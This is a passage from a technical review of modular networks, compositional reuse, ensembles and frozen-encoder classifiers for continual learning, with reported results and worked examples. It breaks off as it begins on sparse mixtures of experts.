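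### Old modules that cannot improve

Freezing a module prevents later training from harming it, but also from improving it. *Representation Ensembling for Synergistic Lifelong Learning with Quasilinear Complexity* (2020) argues that merely avoiding forgetting "sets the goal unnecessarily low", because new data should improve performance on both past and future tasks.

*A Deep Learning Framework for Lifelong Machine Learning* (2021) illustrates the problem using a network that learned to recognise the digit 0 from a few examples and then learned either the letter O or the letter Z. Without connections from the new units back to the old task, further training on 0 brought almost no improvement. Adding these connections lets the old task use what the network learned later, but it also removes the guarantee against forgetting, and performance on 0 dropped at first.

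Rusu and colleagues' game scores support the claim that frozen modules still pass knowledge forwards to later tasks, but a more recent test shows that this depends on the connections. Kushawaha and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on 12 tasks in sequence, such as closing a box and opening a door. Separate networks succeeded 90.3% of the time on average, and the original progressive design 77.4%. The progressive design failed completely on two tasks, assembly and placing an object on a shelf, where the separate networks succeeded 86% and 90.5% of the time. On the other ten tasks, it did slightly better than the separate networks, averaging about 93% against 91%.

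Kushawaha and colleagues then added a gate to each sideways connection, a learned number between 0 and 1 that can turn down unhelpful features, and used the thin matrices described above. Their version succeeded 97.8% of the time, and its frozen columns still prevented forgetting. Freezing old modules therefore still allows substantial forward transfer, as long as a new module can ignore them when they don't help.

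This answers only half of the objection, because the first task in a sequence still gains nothing from the eleven that follow. If data for an old task become available again, a designer could train a second column for it, with access to everything learned since. That would improve performance without overwriting the original, but the system would grow by another column and have to choose between two modules for the same task. Lee and colleagues' mixture can keep training the old expert, because its design does not require that expert to stay unchanged.

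## Can old modules be recombined for new tasks? Tests from 2018 to 2025

A progressive network connects each new column to every old one, whether or not the connection helps. Compositionality is the more ambitious claim that a system can pick out a few old modules and connect them in a new way to solve a new task. If a network has ten modules at each of three layers and uses one per layer, its 30 modules can form 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 paths. Adding one module to each layer raises the number to 1,331.

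Most of those paths may be useless, though, and trying every one on a new task could take more computation than training a new network. The modules also have to keep working when they are combined in new ways. Suppose one module adds 1 and another doubles its input. Adding first turns 3 into 8, and doubling first turns it into 7, so the same two modules can serve two tasks. But if the doubling module trained only on small numbers, it may fail when a different module passes it 500.

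### New questions from familiar words

In 2016 Andreas and colleagues introduced neural module networks, which assemble trained modules into a network for each question about an image. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested whether such networks can handle new combinations of familiar words. Each image contained five letters or digits, and each question asked whether one character was to the left of, to the right of, above or below another. With 36 characters and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first-named character with only one other character, so the networks trained on 144 questions, less than 3% of the total, and had to answer the rest.

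The module networks used three modules, one for each of the two characters and one for the relation. In the tree layout, both character modules processed the image and the relation module combined their outputs. In the chain layout, the image passed through the three modules one after another. The tree answered the new questions almost perfectly. The chain did barely better than chance, although it learned the task easily when training included every question. Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, fell in between, with error rates of 13.7% and 34.7%.

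A modular network therefore worked well only if its modules were connected in a way that matched the problem. In these tests the researchers had supplied the right layout. When the layout had to be learned, with the tree and the chain as the options, the result depended heavily on the starting point. With one type of module, networks that initially gave the tree a probability of 90% ended with an error rate of 0.2%, while those that started at 10% almost stopped using the tree and ended with an error rate of 31.9%. Bahdanau and colleagues thought that even 10% would be a lucky start in a realistic problem, which would have far more possible layouts.

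They also tried fixing the tree and letting training decide which words each module responded to. In the hardest version, the average error was 27.2%. When the training questions paired each character with two partners instead of one, nine runs out of ten were almost perfect, so a little more variety in the questions could replace some of the knowledge that designers would otherwise build in.

The comparison with general-purpose networks is harder to interpret. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) points out that module networks start with the best layout, an advantage the general-purpose networks lack. MAC generalised very well in three of its 15 runs on the hardest version. In those runs, some of its units had come to focus on one character and some on the other, much like the modules of the tree.

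### Ideal modules and learned ones

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, measured how much worse networks perform when they have to learn the division into modules during training. They used artificial tasks in which a signal selects one of several rules. For the inputs 1 and 2, for example, the answer is 3 if the signal selects addition and 2 if it selects multiplication. They trained about 20,000 networks on tasks with 2 to 32 rules, always with as many modules as rules.

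The ideal version, in which the researchers assigned each rule to its own module, did best in most of the comparisons, and its advantage was largest when there were many rules. Networks that had to learn the assignment usually did better than a single undivided network, though often only slightly. With few rules, the undivided network sometimes did better.

With learned assignments, some modules went unused and others had to cover several rules, a problem Mittal and colleagues call collapse. Giving the router only the rule signal helped slightly. Collapse and poor specialisation both got worse as the number of rules grew, although good specialisation would have helped most when there were many rules. Every training step used new data, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the failure. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* likewise notes that a modular network's design guarantees that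 its parts can be combined, but not that they will specialise.

Some of these tests used inputs or sequence lengths outside the training range, but none held back particular combinations of rules from training. The study therefore shows how hard it is for training to find the right parts, but not whether those parts would work in new combinations.

Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues addressed that question mathematically in *Discovering Modular Solutions That Generalize Compositionally* (2023). They used a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. In the simplest form, it stores several sets of weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_M$ and mixes them for each task:

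$$W = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m \phi_m,$$

where the numbers $\alpha_m$ describe the task. *Modular Deep Learning* (2023) calls such modules "entangled", because the routing and the computation cannot be separated. They are less independent than the columns of a progressive network.

Schug and colleagues built a "teacher" with known modules and trained a "student" to reproduce its behaviour on many tasks, each using only a few of the modules. They proved that if the student has unlimited data and makes no errors in training, it recovers the teacher's modules up to a linear transformation. It can then handle every combination of them, though the number of combinations it must be trained on grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Going from ten modules to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible three-module combinations from 120 to 1,140 but only doubles the number needed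 in training.

"Up to a linear transformation" means that the student's modules can be mixtures of the teacher's. If the teacher's modules are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the student might learn (1, 1) and (1, −1). Adding half of each gives (1, 0), so a student that can mix its modules freely loses nothing. A system that has to select one whole module at a time could not recover (1, 0) this way. In experiments with limited data, modular students could still generalise to new combinations, while undivided networks did not.

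### Searching from the most similar task

Schug and colleagues' student could learn from many tasks at once, whereas a continual learner must learn them one at a time. A 2022 survey, *How to Reuse and Compose Knowledge for a Lifetime of Tasks*, classified the existing work and found that the vast majority of lifelong-learning methods did not learn explicitly compositional structures.

*Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) described one of the exceptions, a system that solves each task with a path through seven modules. If each of 100 earlier tasks had left its own module at every layer, there would be 100⁷ (a hundred trillion) possible paths, but the system searches only seven.

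The system first looks for the most similar earlier task. It runs the new training images through each old path and classifies each image by the labels of the images with the closest features. The path with the highest accuracy becomes the starting point. Each candidate path keeps its early modules up to some layer and uses new modules from there to the output. The system trains the new modules while the old ones stay frozen, then keeps the candidate that does best on validation data.

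Veniat and colleagues also built a benchmark for transfer, because they found the usual ones uninformative. On one standard sequence of ten image tasks, their system shared no modules and reached 83% accuracy, against 82% for separate networks. In most of the new sequences, the last task is related to the first, with four unrelated tasks in between. The table gives the accuracy on the last task.

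| Last task | Separate networks | Progressive network | Veniat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first task again, with a tenth of the data | 36% | 65% | 72% |
| The first task again, with ten times the data | 71% | 54% | 72% |
| The first task with its labels shuffled and a tenth of the data | 37% | 62% | 70% |
| The first task with new background colours and only 50 examples | 60% | 70% | 62% |
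| Unrelated to any earlier task | 71% | 56% | 70% |

When the labels changed, which was the kind of difference the search's designers expected, the system correctly reused the old path and replaced only the end. When the colours changed, the ideal solution was to replace the first module and keep the rest, but the search does not allow an old module to follow a new one. A simpler system that retrained only its first layer reached 95%.

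When Veniat and colleagues started the search from a random earlier task instead of using the similarity test to choose one, the system learned not to share any modules. On unrelated tasks, the progressive network did worse than separate networks, apparently because its connections to irrelevant columns interfered with learning.

The clearest gain came on a sequence of 100 tasks, many with only 25 training images. The system averaged 75% accuracy, compared with 57% for separate networks, and used 102 MB of memory instead of 244 MB. However, it needed about seven times as much computation because it trained seven candidates for each task, although they could run in parallel.

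The system needs the task label in training and at test time. Its old modules stay frozen, so old tasks cannot benefit from new data. In the sequence that ended by repeating the first task with ten times more data, the system reached 72% accuracy on the repeated task, but its accuracy on the original version stayed at 37%.

### Learning the combination before changing the parts

In *Lifelong Learning of Compositional Structures*, Mendez and Eaton (2020) allowed old modules to change, but only after the system had learned how to use them for a new task. The system first trains a small set of modules jointly on four tasks, arranging them at random to encourage reuse. Any module can appear at any depth of the network. In the basic version, each layer's output is a weighted average of all the modules' outputs, with separate weights for each task.

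When a new task arrives, the system freezes the components and learns only how to combine them. It then fixes the combination and briefly updates the components, usually with some protection for earlier tasks, such as replay. It can also try one new component per task. Training alternates between running with and without the new component, and the system keeps it only if it improves validation accuracy.

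The order of these steps made a large difference. On ten tasks that each required telling two handwritten digits apart, Mendez and Eaton turned off all protection for earlier tasks during the updates. Average accuracy at the end was still 96.5%, compared with 67.4% when the components and their combinations trained at the same time, and 64.4% for one network shared by all the tasks.

Reusing old components was sometimes not enough. On 20 tasks with photographs of different objects, the two-stage system with replay reached 58.7% accuracy with a fixed set of components, less than the 65.8% it reached when everything trained together. Adding components raised accuracy to 77.6%.

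Mendez and Eaton also replaced each task's fixed weights with a small router that chose weights for each image. Components frozen after the first four tasks then reached 77.2% on the same photographs, up from 48.8% with fixed weights. Better routing could therefore help nearly as much as new components, which casts doubt on the conclusion that the system lacked the right ones. However, each task had its own router, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra capacity.

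The largest advantage over a single network appeared when the tasks were varied. On a mixture of 40 tasks with digits, clothes and birds, the full system averaged 86.5% and a single shared network 47.4%. On the bird tasks, which had ten species each, the shared network scored 7.1%, worse than guessing. The tasks of predicting exam scores in 139 London schools were very similar, and there a single linear model slightly outperformed the compositional one.

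Mendez and Eaton also checked whether a component keeps its function in different settings. They trained a system on ten tasks that involved drawing a "4", then varied how strongly it used one component. This changed the thickness of the lines in both tasks they examined, though the effect was much weaker in later layers. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one component and very simple tasks, and they acknowledged that they had no proper measure of how compositional their solutions were.

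### A familiarity score for every module

Both of these systems use the task label at test time to look up the right combination. Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition*, wanted to do without the label. They gave each module a small companion network that reconstructs the module's input from its output, and used the reconstruction error to measure how familiar the input was, as Expert Gate did for whole experts. Each layer averages its modules' outputs, weighted by familiarity. In a simplified form of the rule they used in practice, the weights are inversely proportional to the error, so errors of 1, 2 and 4 give weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7.

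If the input is unusual for every module in a layer, the system adds a new one. In a first "projection phase" of training, the new module learns to produce outputs that resemble the inputs the modules after it were trained on. This addresses the problem of the doubling module that receives 500. Modules from earlier tasks stay frozen, and the system must still be told during training when a new task begins.

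Ostapenko and colleagues tested it on Veniat and colleagues' five short sequences, using a smaller, four-layer network. They also built modified versions of the two earlier systems that could not look up the combination for each task. The table shows averages over the five sequences.

| System | Use of task labels at test time | Accuracy | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | Full | 63.2% | 23.2 |
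| Veniat and colleagues | Full | 65.3% | 16.6 |
| Veniat and colleagues, taking the most confident path | None | 38.2% | 16.4 |
| Mendez and Eaton (adapted), one router per task | Full | 63.3% | 17.0 |
| Mendez and Eaton (adapted), one shared router | Output layer only | 24.8% | 15.3 |
| Ostapenko and colleagues | None | 63.3% | 18.4 |

The familiarity scores were a good substitute for task labels on four of the five sequences. The system did poorly on the sequence with shuffled class labels, where the first and last tasks contain the same kinds of image and an image doesn't show which task's answer is wanted. On the other four, it averaged about 65%, the same as Veniat and colleagues' system with task labels. The shared router did far worse, even though the modules it chose from were frozen.

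The most direct test of recombination used coloured digits. Ostapenko and colleagues trained the system on five tasks, each with a different pair of digits in a different combination of foreground and background colours, then tested it on all 25 pairings of digits and colours, 20 of which were new. On 0 and 1 with their colours swapped, it was 24 percentage points more accurate than Veniat and colleagues' system, which could only repeat the path it had stored for those digits. Without the projection phase, the system performed poorly on new pairings. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the system's settings using the test data for the new pairings.

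Local scores became less reliable as the library grew. On a sequence of 100 tasks, the familiarity-based system reached 63.9% with 32 modules, while Veniat and colleagues' system reached 68.9% with 142. Adding modules to the familiarity-based system did not close the gap, as a version with 98 reached only about 61%. The system also has to run every module in a layer to obtain the scores, so each prediction takes more computation as the library grows.

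### What made a division useful

In most of the successes, people supplied part of the division. Bahdanau and colleagues chose the tree, and Veniat and colleagues assumed that related tasks differ mainly near the output. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (December 2025) reports a result that fits this pattern, from networks that learned functions such as a bell curve in two variables. When the designers gave each variable its own channel, the channels learned to compute the squares the formula requires, and the network generalised far outside its training range.

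When a system had to learn its own division into modules, its training data had to include the same parts in different combinations. One extra partner per character was enough to make most of Bahdanau and colleagues' runs succeed, and Schug and colleagues' proof also depends on varied combinations. This requirement is particularly difficult for continual learning, because a module trained on a single task has worked in only one combination, so its training doesn't reward reusability. Mendez and Eaton avoided the problem by training on their first four tasks together, and the projection phase avoids part of it by fitting new modules to old ones.

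Recombination may not require separate modules. In *Attention as a Hypernetwork*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the networks behind most language models. Transformers can sometimes solve problems that combine familiar parts in new ways, and the researchers traced this ability to a compact internal code that specifies which operations to apply and that the network can recombine. But a transformer's operations share weights, so this kind of recombination does not protect against forgetting the way frozen modules do.

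## Ensembles against forgetting: the theory of averaging and the tests of 2021 to 2024

A system that recombines old modules has to choose the right ones and connect them in the right order. An ensemble avoids both steps because every member attempts the whole task, and the system averages their outputs or counts their votes. This relies on collective aggregation, the claim that many diverse predictors do better together than one. In continual learning, aggregation helps only if the members forget different things.

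### When averaging cancels errors

Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, worked out exactly how much averaging gains. Let $d$ be the target, $o_i$ the output of member $i$, and $w_i$ its weight in the average, with the weights adding up to 1. If the ensemble's output is $\bar{o} = \sum_i w_i o_i$, then

$$(d - \bar{o})^2 = \sum_i w_i (d - o_i)^2 - \sum_i w_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2.$$

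The ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the spread of their outputs. Each member's gap from the target is the sum of the ensemble's gap, $d - \bar{o}$, and the member's own deviation from the ensemble, $\bar{o} - o_i$. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives the ensemble's squared error, the spread and a cross term, which is zero because deviations from a mean sum to zero.

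Averaging does almost nothing about forgetting that all the members of an ensemble share. Suppose the target is 1 and three equally weighted networks output 0.6, 1.0 and 1.7. Their average squared error is 0.217 and the variance of their outputs is 0.207. The ensemble's squared error is the difference, 0.01. If all three networks have forgotten the task and output 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, their average squared error is 0.647 but the variance is only 0.007, so the ensemble's squared error is still 0.64.

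The identity compares the ensemble with its average member, not its best. In the first case the second network was exactly right, so a router that picked it would have beaten averaging.

The spread can also serve as a warning, because measuring it doesn't require the right answers. The ensemble's error cannot be negative, so the members' average error is at least as large as the spread. But Krogh and Vedelsby note that a small spread does not imply a small error. In the example, the networks that had forgotten the task agreed far more closely than the ones that remembered it.

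Different starting weights make the members of an ensemble disagree, but this may not be enough to prevent forgetting. For example, three copies of the two-weight model can learn task A (input (1, 1), target 2) and then task B (input (1, 0), target 0) from starting weights of (−0.5, 0.5), (0, 0) and (0.5, −0.5). After task A their weights are (0.5, 1.5), (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.5), and all three solve it. Task B then sets the first weight of each copy to 0, so their outputs on A become 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The average is 1, the same as the single model's output, so the squared error is again 1. Although the copies disagree, task B moved their average output in the same direction as the single model's.

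### Keeping every classifier and counting votes

*Learn++* (Polikar, Udpa and colleagues, 2001) introduced an early ensemble for data that arrive in batches. It trains new classifiers on each batch alone and keeps all the old ones unchanged. Every classifier votes on every input, and votes count for more if the classifier did better on data from its own batch. When choosing training examples for the next classifier, the system favours those that the ensemble still gets wrong.

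In one test, Polikar and colleagues divided 1,200 handwritten digits into six batches and added 30 small networks for each batch. Accuracy on unfamiliar digits rose from 82% after the first batch to 93% after the last, while a larger network trained on all 1,200 digits at once reached 95%. Each small network alone was right only a little more than half the time, so much of the accuracy came from voting.

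Every batch in that test contained all ten digits. When a later batch introduces a new class, the older classifiers cannot recognise it and always vote for something else. If all votes count equally, 60 old classifiers that agree on a wrong answer will outvote 30 new ones that are right. Muhlbaier, Topalis and Polikar (2009), in *Learn++.NC*, call this problem "outvoting" and address it by adjusting the voting weights dynamically. Learn++ still coped fairly well with new classes in a gas-sensor test, where its accuracy rose from 61% to 88% as data on new vapours arrived. But keeping the old classifiers intact can make it harder to learn something new, even though the new classifiers have no frozen weights.

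### A frozen encoder and 1,024 classifiers

Twenty years after Learn++, Shanahan and colleagues designed an ensemble for the task-free setting. An encoder first turns each image into a vector of features. For colour photographs, they used a 50-layer network already trained on the large ImageNet collection without labels, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image. They froze its weights, so this part of the system cannot forget.

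The features then go to an ensemble of 1,024 classifiers, each a single layer with one row of weights per class. Each classifier also has a key, a fixed random vector of the same length as the encoder's output. The system finds the 32 classifiers whose keys are closest in direction to the image's features and averages their outputs, giving more weight to the closer keys. The keys act as a router, which cannot forget either because the keys never change.

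If $z$ is the vector of features, a classifier's output for class $c$ is

$$v_c = \tau \tanh\!\left(\frac{u_c \cdot z + b_c}{\tau}\right),$$

where $u_c$ is the row of weights for that class, $b_c$ is a constant that the classifier also learns, and $\tau$ is 250. The tanh function keeps every output between −250 and 250. The loss is minus the ensemble's output for the correct class, so training simply tries to raise that output.

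The loss that Shanahan and colleagues chose matters for forgetting because a picture of a cat affects only the weights for cats. Classifiers normally use a softmax loss, which raises the score of the correct class and lowers all the others. If the data contain only cats and dogs for a while, the softmax loss keeps lowering the scores for trucks and ships, which the system may have learned earlier.

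In an invented example with two features, a cat has the features (2, −1), a truck has (2, 1), and all the weights start at zero. The training procedure ignores the size of each gradient and moves every weight by a fixed step of 0.1 in the helpful direction. Ten steps on the cat bring the cat weights to (1, −1), and ten steps on the truck then bring the truck weights to (1, 1). The tanh barely changes such small numbers, so the cat scores 3 as a cat and 1 as a truck, and the truck scores the reverse. The classifier gets both right, although it was never trained on them together.

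However, training on the truck also raised the cat's score as a truck from 0 to 1. After forty steps on the truck instead of ten, the truck weights would be (4, 4), and the cat would score 4 as a truck and only 3 as a cat. The method therefore needs roughly equal numbers of examples from each class.

Even with balanced data, a single classifier of this kind often performs poorly, because the intended increases only slightly exceed the side effects. Shanahan and colleagues expected averaging over many classifiers to strengthen this weak tendency to be right. They also expected similar images to select the same classifiers, so that each would specialise in the classes near its key.

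### The results, with and without an ordering problem

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The system saw each image about once and had to choose among all the classes without a task label. For comparison, the researchers attached two single classifiers to the same frozen encoder, one with the usual softmax and one with the tanh output and the new loss. For the MNIST digits, all three systems used a much simpler encoder trained on handwritten characters from other alphabets.

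| Test | Single, softmax | Single, tanh | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five tasks | 23.2% | 11.8% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10, one class at a time | 10.6% | 9.3% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10, gradual change | 11.4% | 9.6% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 3.8% | 1.9% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100, gradual change | 6.9% | 3.7% | 39.0% |
| MNIST, five tasks | 61.7% | 76.7% | 91.0% |
| MNIST, gradual change | 56.8% | 64.9% | 84.2% |

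The best earlier result on the five CIFAR-10 tasks was 61.3%, from GDumb, which stores some of the images and retrains a network on them from scratch each time it has to make predictions. The best on CIFAR-100 was 20.1%, from Lee and colleagues' Dirichlet process mixture. On MNIST, the mixture did slightly better than the ensemble, with 93.2%. GDumb also beat the ensemble on MNIST when there were fewer digit images, by 91.9% to 83.5%. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that none of these rivals had a pre-trained encoder, so the large margins on photographs are weak evidence about ensembles as such.

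The single classifiers are a fairer comparison because they used the same features. They still forgot almost everything on CIFAR, so a frozen encoder alone did not prevent this. But the ensemble also had far more capacity. Each classifier has 20,490 trainable parameters for ten classes, and the whole ensemble has about 21 million. The researchers did not compare the ensemble with a single classifier of the same size.

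They also ran the systems on shuffled data, with all the classes mixed together throughout. On CIFAR-10 the single softmax classifier then reached 83.4%. The ensemble reached 77.5%, about the same as on the five tasks in sequence. On shuffled CIFAR-100 the ensemble was slightly ahead, by 48.0% to 46.4%. Its main advantage was that it tolerated a bad ordering. Pooling also improved on a single tanh classifier, which reached only 61.9% on shuffled CIFAR-10, but part of that improvement made up for a weakness of the unusual loss.

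Accuracy on the five CIFAR-10 tasks fell sharply as the ensemble shrank, from 79.0% with 1,024 classifiers to 64.6% with 128 and 36.4% with 16.

The evidence for specialisation is weaker. If it matters that only the nearest classifiers respond, selecting more of them should reduce accuracy. The researchers tried this only on the smaller MNIST test. Accuracy was 83.5% with 32 classifiers per image, 84.0% with 64, 83.3% with 128 and 82.7% with 192. They took the slow decline as a sign that specialisation was working as expected, but each figure varied by about a percentage point from run to run, so the differences could be due to chance.

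### Forgetting scores for a classifier that never learned

When the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 arrived one at a time, the ensemble reached 54.1% accuracy and the single softmax classifier 1.0%, no better than guessing. Yet the single classifier had the lower forgetting score, 4.2 points against the ensemble's 12.4, so judging by forgetting alone would rank the worse system first.

Adding the forgetting score to the final accuracy gives each system's average best accuracy, 66.5% for the ensemble and 5.2% for the single classifier. The ensemble therefore lost about 19% of its best accuracy, and the single classifier about 81%. On the five CIFAR-10 tasks, the single softmax classifier did learn each task before forgetting it, so the raw forgetting scores, 7.5 points for the ensemble and 57.3 for the classifier, compare the two more accurately.

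### The same features without an ensemble

A much simpler classifier can also avoid forgetting on frozen features. Janson, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning*, averaged the features of all the training images in each class and assigned each new image to the class with the nearest average. Learning a new class adds an average and doesn't change the others. If a class has $n$ images and average $\mu$, an additional image with features $z$ changes the average to $\mu + (z - \mu)/(n+1)$, so the system doesn't have to store any images.

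On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with features from a frozen vision transformer, this method reached 83.7% accuracy, while a trained layer on the same features reached 17.7%. Changing only the rule for building the classifier therefore raised accuracy by 66 percentage points, without any voting or averaging of predictors. Training on all the tasks together reached 90.9%.

The loss that Shanahan and colleagues used has a similar effect to taking class averages. Each image pushes its class's row of weights towards the image's pattern of features, so the row becomes a rough record of which features are usually positive or negative for that class. Much of the ensemble's resistance to forgetting may come from keeping these records separate.

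McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, improved on class averages in two steps. Plain averages work badly when many features rise and fall together, because classes then look more alike than they are. RanPAC corrects for this by keeping two running sums over all the training examples,

$$G = \sum h h^{\top}, \qquad C = \sum h y^{\top},$$

where $h$ is the vector of features and $y$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The classifier's weights are $(G + \lambda I)^{-1} C$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. These are the weights that minimise the squared error over all the examples, with a penalty on large weights. For a given $\lambda$, they are the same whatever order the examples arrive in, since a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

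In the other step, which comes before the sums, RanPAC multiplies the encoder's features by a fixed random matrix to make 10,000 new features and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. This lets the classifier use combinations of the original features. The matrix is never trained, so later tasks cannot overwrite it. The table gives the final accuracy on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks, with two frozen encoders.

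| Classifier | 50-layer network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | 61.5% | 83.4% |
| Corrected for correlated features | 73.3% | 87.0% |
| Corrected, with random features | 75.5% | 89.0% |

All three results with the 50-layer network are better than the 55.3% that the ensemble of 1,024 classifiers reached with a network of the same type. The comparison isn't exact, because the two networks were pre-trained differently, RanPAC enlarged the photographs more, and the ensemble learned in 20 tasks instead of ten. But it gives no sign that an ensemble is needed.

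The gradual version of CIFAR-100 supports the same conclusion. Without sharp boundaries between tasks, the ensemble's accuracy fell from 55.3% to 39.0%, a drop that Shanahan and colleagues did not explain. McDonnell and colleagues used a very similar schedule with the transformer, and their method reached the same final accuracy as with ten separate tasks. Gradual change is therefore not harder in itself once the encoder is frozen, so the ensemble's losses must come from how its classifiers learn.

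The ensemble also resembles RanPAC, even though it has 1,024 parts. Its keys are random and fixed, and selecting the nearest 32 is a nonlinear step. Apart from the tanh, the ensemble is equivalent to one very wide linear classifier whose inputs are many copies of the features, with the keys switching each copy on or off. RanPAC's accuracy with the transformer rose from 71.6% with 100 random features to 89.0% with 15,000, and random features without the nonlinear function gave no benefit. The ensemble may benefit from size for the same reason, in which case its gains come more from a wide, fixed expansion of the features than from combining many independent predictions.

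All these methods depend on the encoder. Class averages identified 196 models of car with 37.7% accuracy using one transformer and 85.6% using CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned pictures. McDonnell and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data included similar images. On pictures in unusual styles such as graffiti and origami, Janson and colleagues got 55.6% accuracy from class averages, compared with 79.1% for training on all the data at once. They argued that tests of continual learning should use data less like the encoder's training data.

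*Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) makes a related objection. It finds that class averages on features from a frozen 18-layer network compare well with a more elaborate method, but it also looks for cases where frozen features make correct classification impossible. If an encoder ignored colour and a later task were to tell red apples from green ones, both kinds of apple would produce the same features, and no number of classifiers could separate them.

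### Several small networks or one large one

Other experiments used ensembles of whole networks that kept learning, without the protection of a frozen encoder. In *Continual Learning Beyond a Single Model*, Doan, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar (2022) trained up to ten networks on a sequence of five CIFAR-100 tasks of five classes each. The networks differed only in their starting weights, and the system received the task labels. Larger ensembles were more accurate at the end and forgot less. The ensemble was almost always more accurate on a task than its best member, which the identity does not guarantee. Averaging the predictions worked slightly better than majority voting or taking the most confident answer.

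Doan and colleagues also tried ensembles whose members shared or mixed their weights, which take little more computation to run than a single network. These showed the stability-plasticity trade-off again, forgetting less than the independent networks but learning each new task less well. The independent networks had the best final accuracy, so ranking the methods by forgetting alone would have given the wrong order.

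Ten full networks have ten times as many weights as one and need about ten times as much computation, so some of the gain might come from size alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CoSCL*, compared one network with five narrower ones that had roughly the same total number of weights. They divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks, either by grouping related classes or at random, and provided task labels. All the systems used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks.

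| System | Weights | Related classes | Random classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 837,000 | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Five networks, averaging their predictions | 901,000 | 43.9% | 55.7% |
| Five networks, combining their features | 773,000 | 57.7% | 73.0% |
| The same, with an agreement penalty and task gates | 799,000 | 60.8% | 76.1% |

The ordinary ensemble, whose members trained independently, did worse than the single network, by about two points after ten tasks and by 8 to 14 points after twenty. The small networks were presumably too weak individually for their disagreement to compensate. Averaging can therefore worsen results on a long sequence of tasks when the whole ensemble has to fit within a single network's budget.

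The version that combined features did better than the single network with fewer weights. Its five parts feed a shared output layer and train together, so a task can adjust how much each part contributes. The result supports building a network from parallel parts, but the parts are no longer separate predictors, and learning in one affects the error that reaches the others. In the full system, a task label also sets a gate on each part, which gives the system some of the benefits of a router.

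Disagreement among networks is useful only if it raises the spread of their predictions by more than it raises their average error. A penalty on disagreement can therefore help, even though Krogh and Vedelsby wanted their networks to disagree as much as possible. Wang and colleagues found that a moderate penalty improved accuracy, while a strong one removed the diversity and caused a large drop.

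Another approach is to keep new tasks from changing every member. SEED, which Rypeść and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a fixed set of experts and trains only one of them on each new task. Each expert represents every class as a bell-shaped distribution over its features, and the system uses the overlap between these distributions to choose which expert to train. All the experts contribute to the prediction.

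The identity shows why this could help. Suppose five experts all output the correct value of 1 on an old task, and a new task moves one of them to 0. The average is then 0.8 and the squared error is 0.04. If the new task had moved all five to 0, the error would be 1. But the protection is temporary, because over a long sequence of tasks each expert will probably be trained on a new one. If five new tasks each moved a different expert to 0, the ensemble would lose the old task completely, so the expert that is learning still needs its own protection against forgetting.

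### Wider and larger single networks

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported in 2022 that wider networks forget less, contrary to what Minsky's forecast would suggest. A designer with memory to spare could therefore widen the network instead of adding members. Wang and colleagues compared the two options by testing two to six small networks that combined their features against a single network widened to match. Widening helped, but on these tasks the combined networks did better, and their lead grew with the number of weights.

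Size may matter mainly when combined with pre-training. Ramasesh and colleagues found in 2022 that large pre-trained image networks forgot much less than networks trained from scratch, and that this resistance grew with network size and the amount of pre-training data. One plausible reason is that a network with good general features needs to change less to learn a new task. The frozen encoders are the extreme case, since they don't change at all.

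The trend has exceptions. Luo and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones forgot more when fine-tuned on one task after another. They suggested that this might be because the larger models performed better to begin with. The result of such a comparison can depend on how forgetting is measured. If a large model's score falls from 60% to 45% and a small one's from 30% to 20%, the large model has lost more points (15 against 10) but a smaller share of its original score (a quarter against a third).

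## Sparse mixtures in large models, and what their experts specialise in, 2017 to 2026

In an ordinary network every input passes through every weight, so a larger network needs more computation for each input. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) avoided most of this extra computation with a sparse mixture of experts, which selects and runs only a few experts for each input. The mixtures of the early 1990s had computed every expert's output and then weighted them. Sparse mixtures have since become a standard design for large language models.

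### One token through four experts

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a vector. The router is usually a single matrix with one row of weights per expert, and multiplying the token's vector by a row gives that expert's score. The layer keeps the $k$ highest scores, turns them into shares with the softmax function, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs in those proportions:

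$$y = \sum_{i \in S} g_i\, E_i(x),$$

where $x$ is the token's vector, $S$ is the set of chosen experts, $g_i$ is the share of expert $i$ and $E_i(x)$ is its output.

Here is an invented example with four experts, $k = 2$ and a token whose vector is (2, 1).

| Expert | Router weights | Score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | not selected |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | not selected |
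| 4 | (0.5, 0) | 1.0 | 0.27 |

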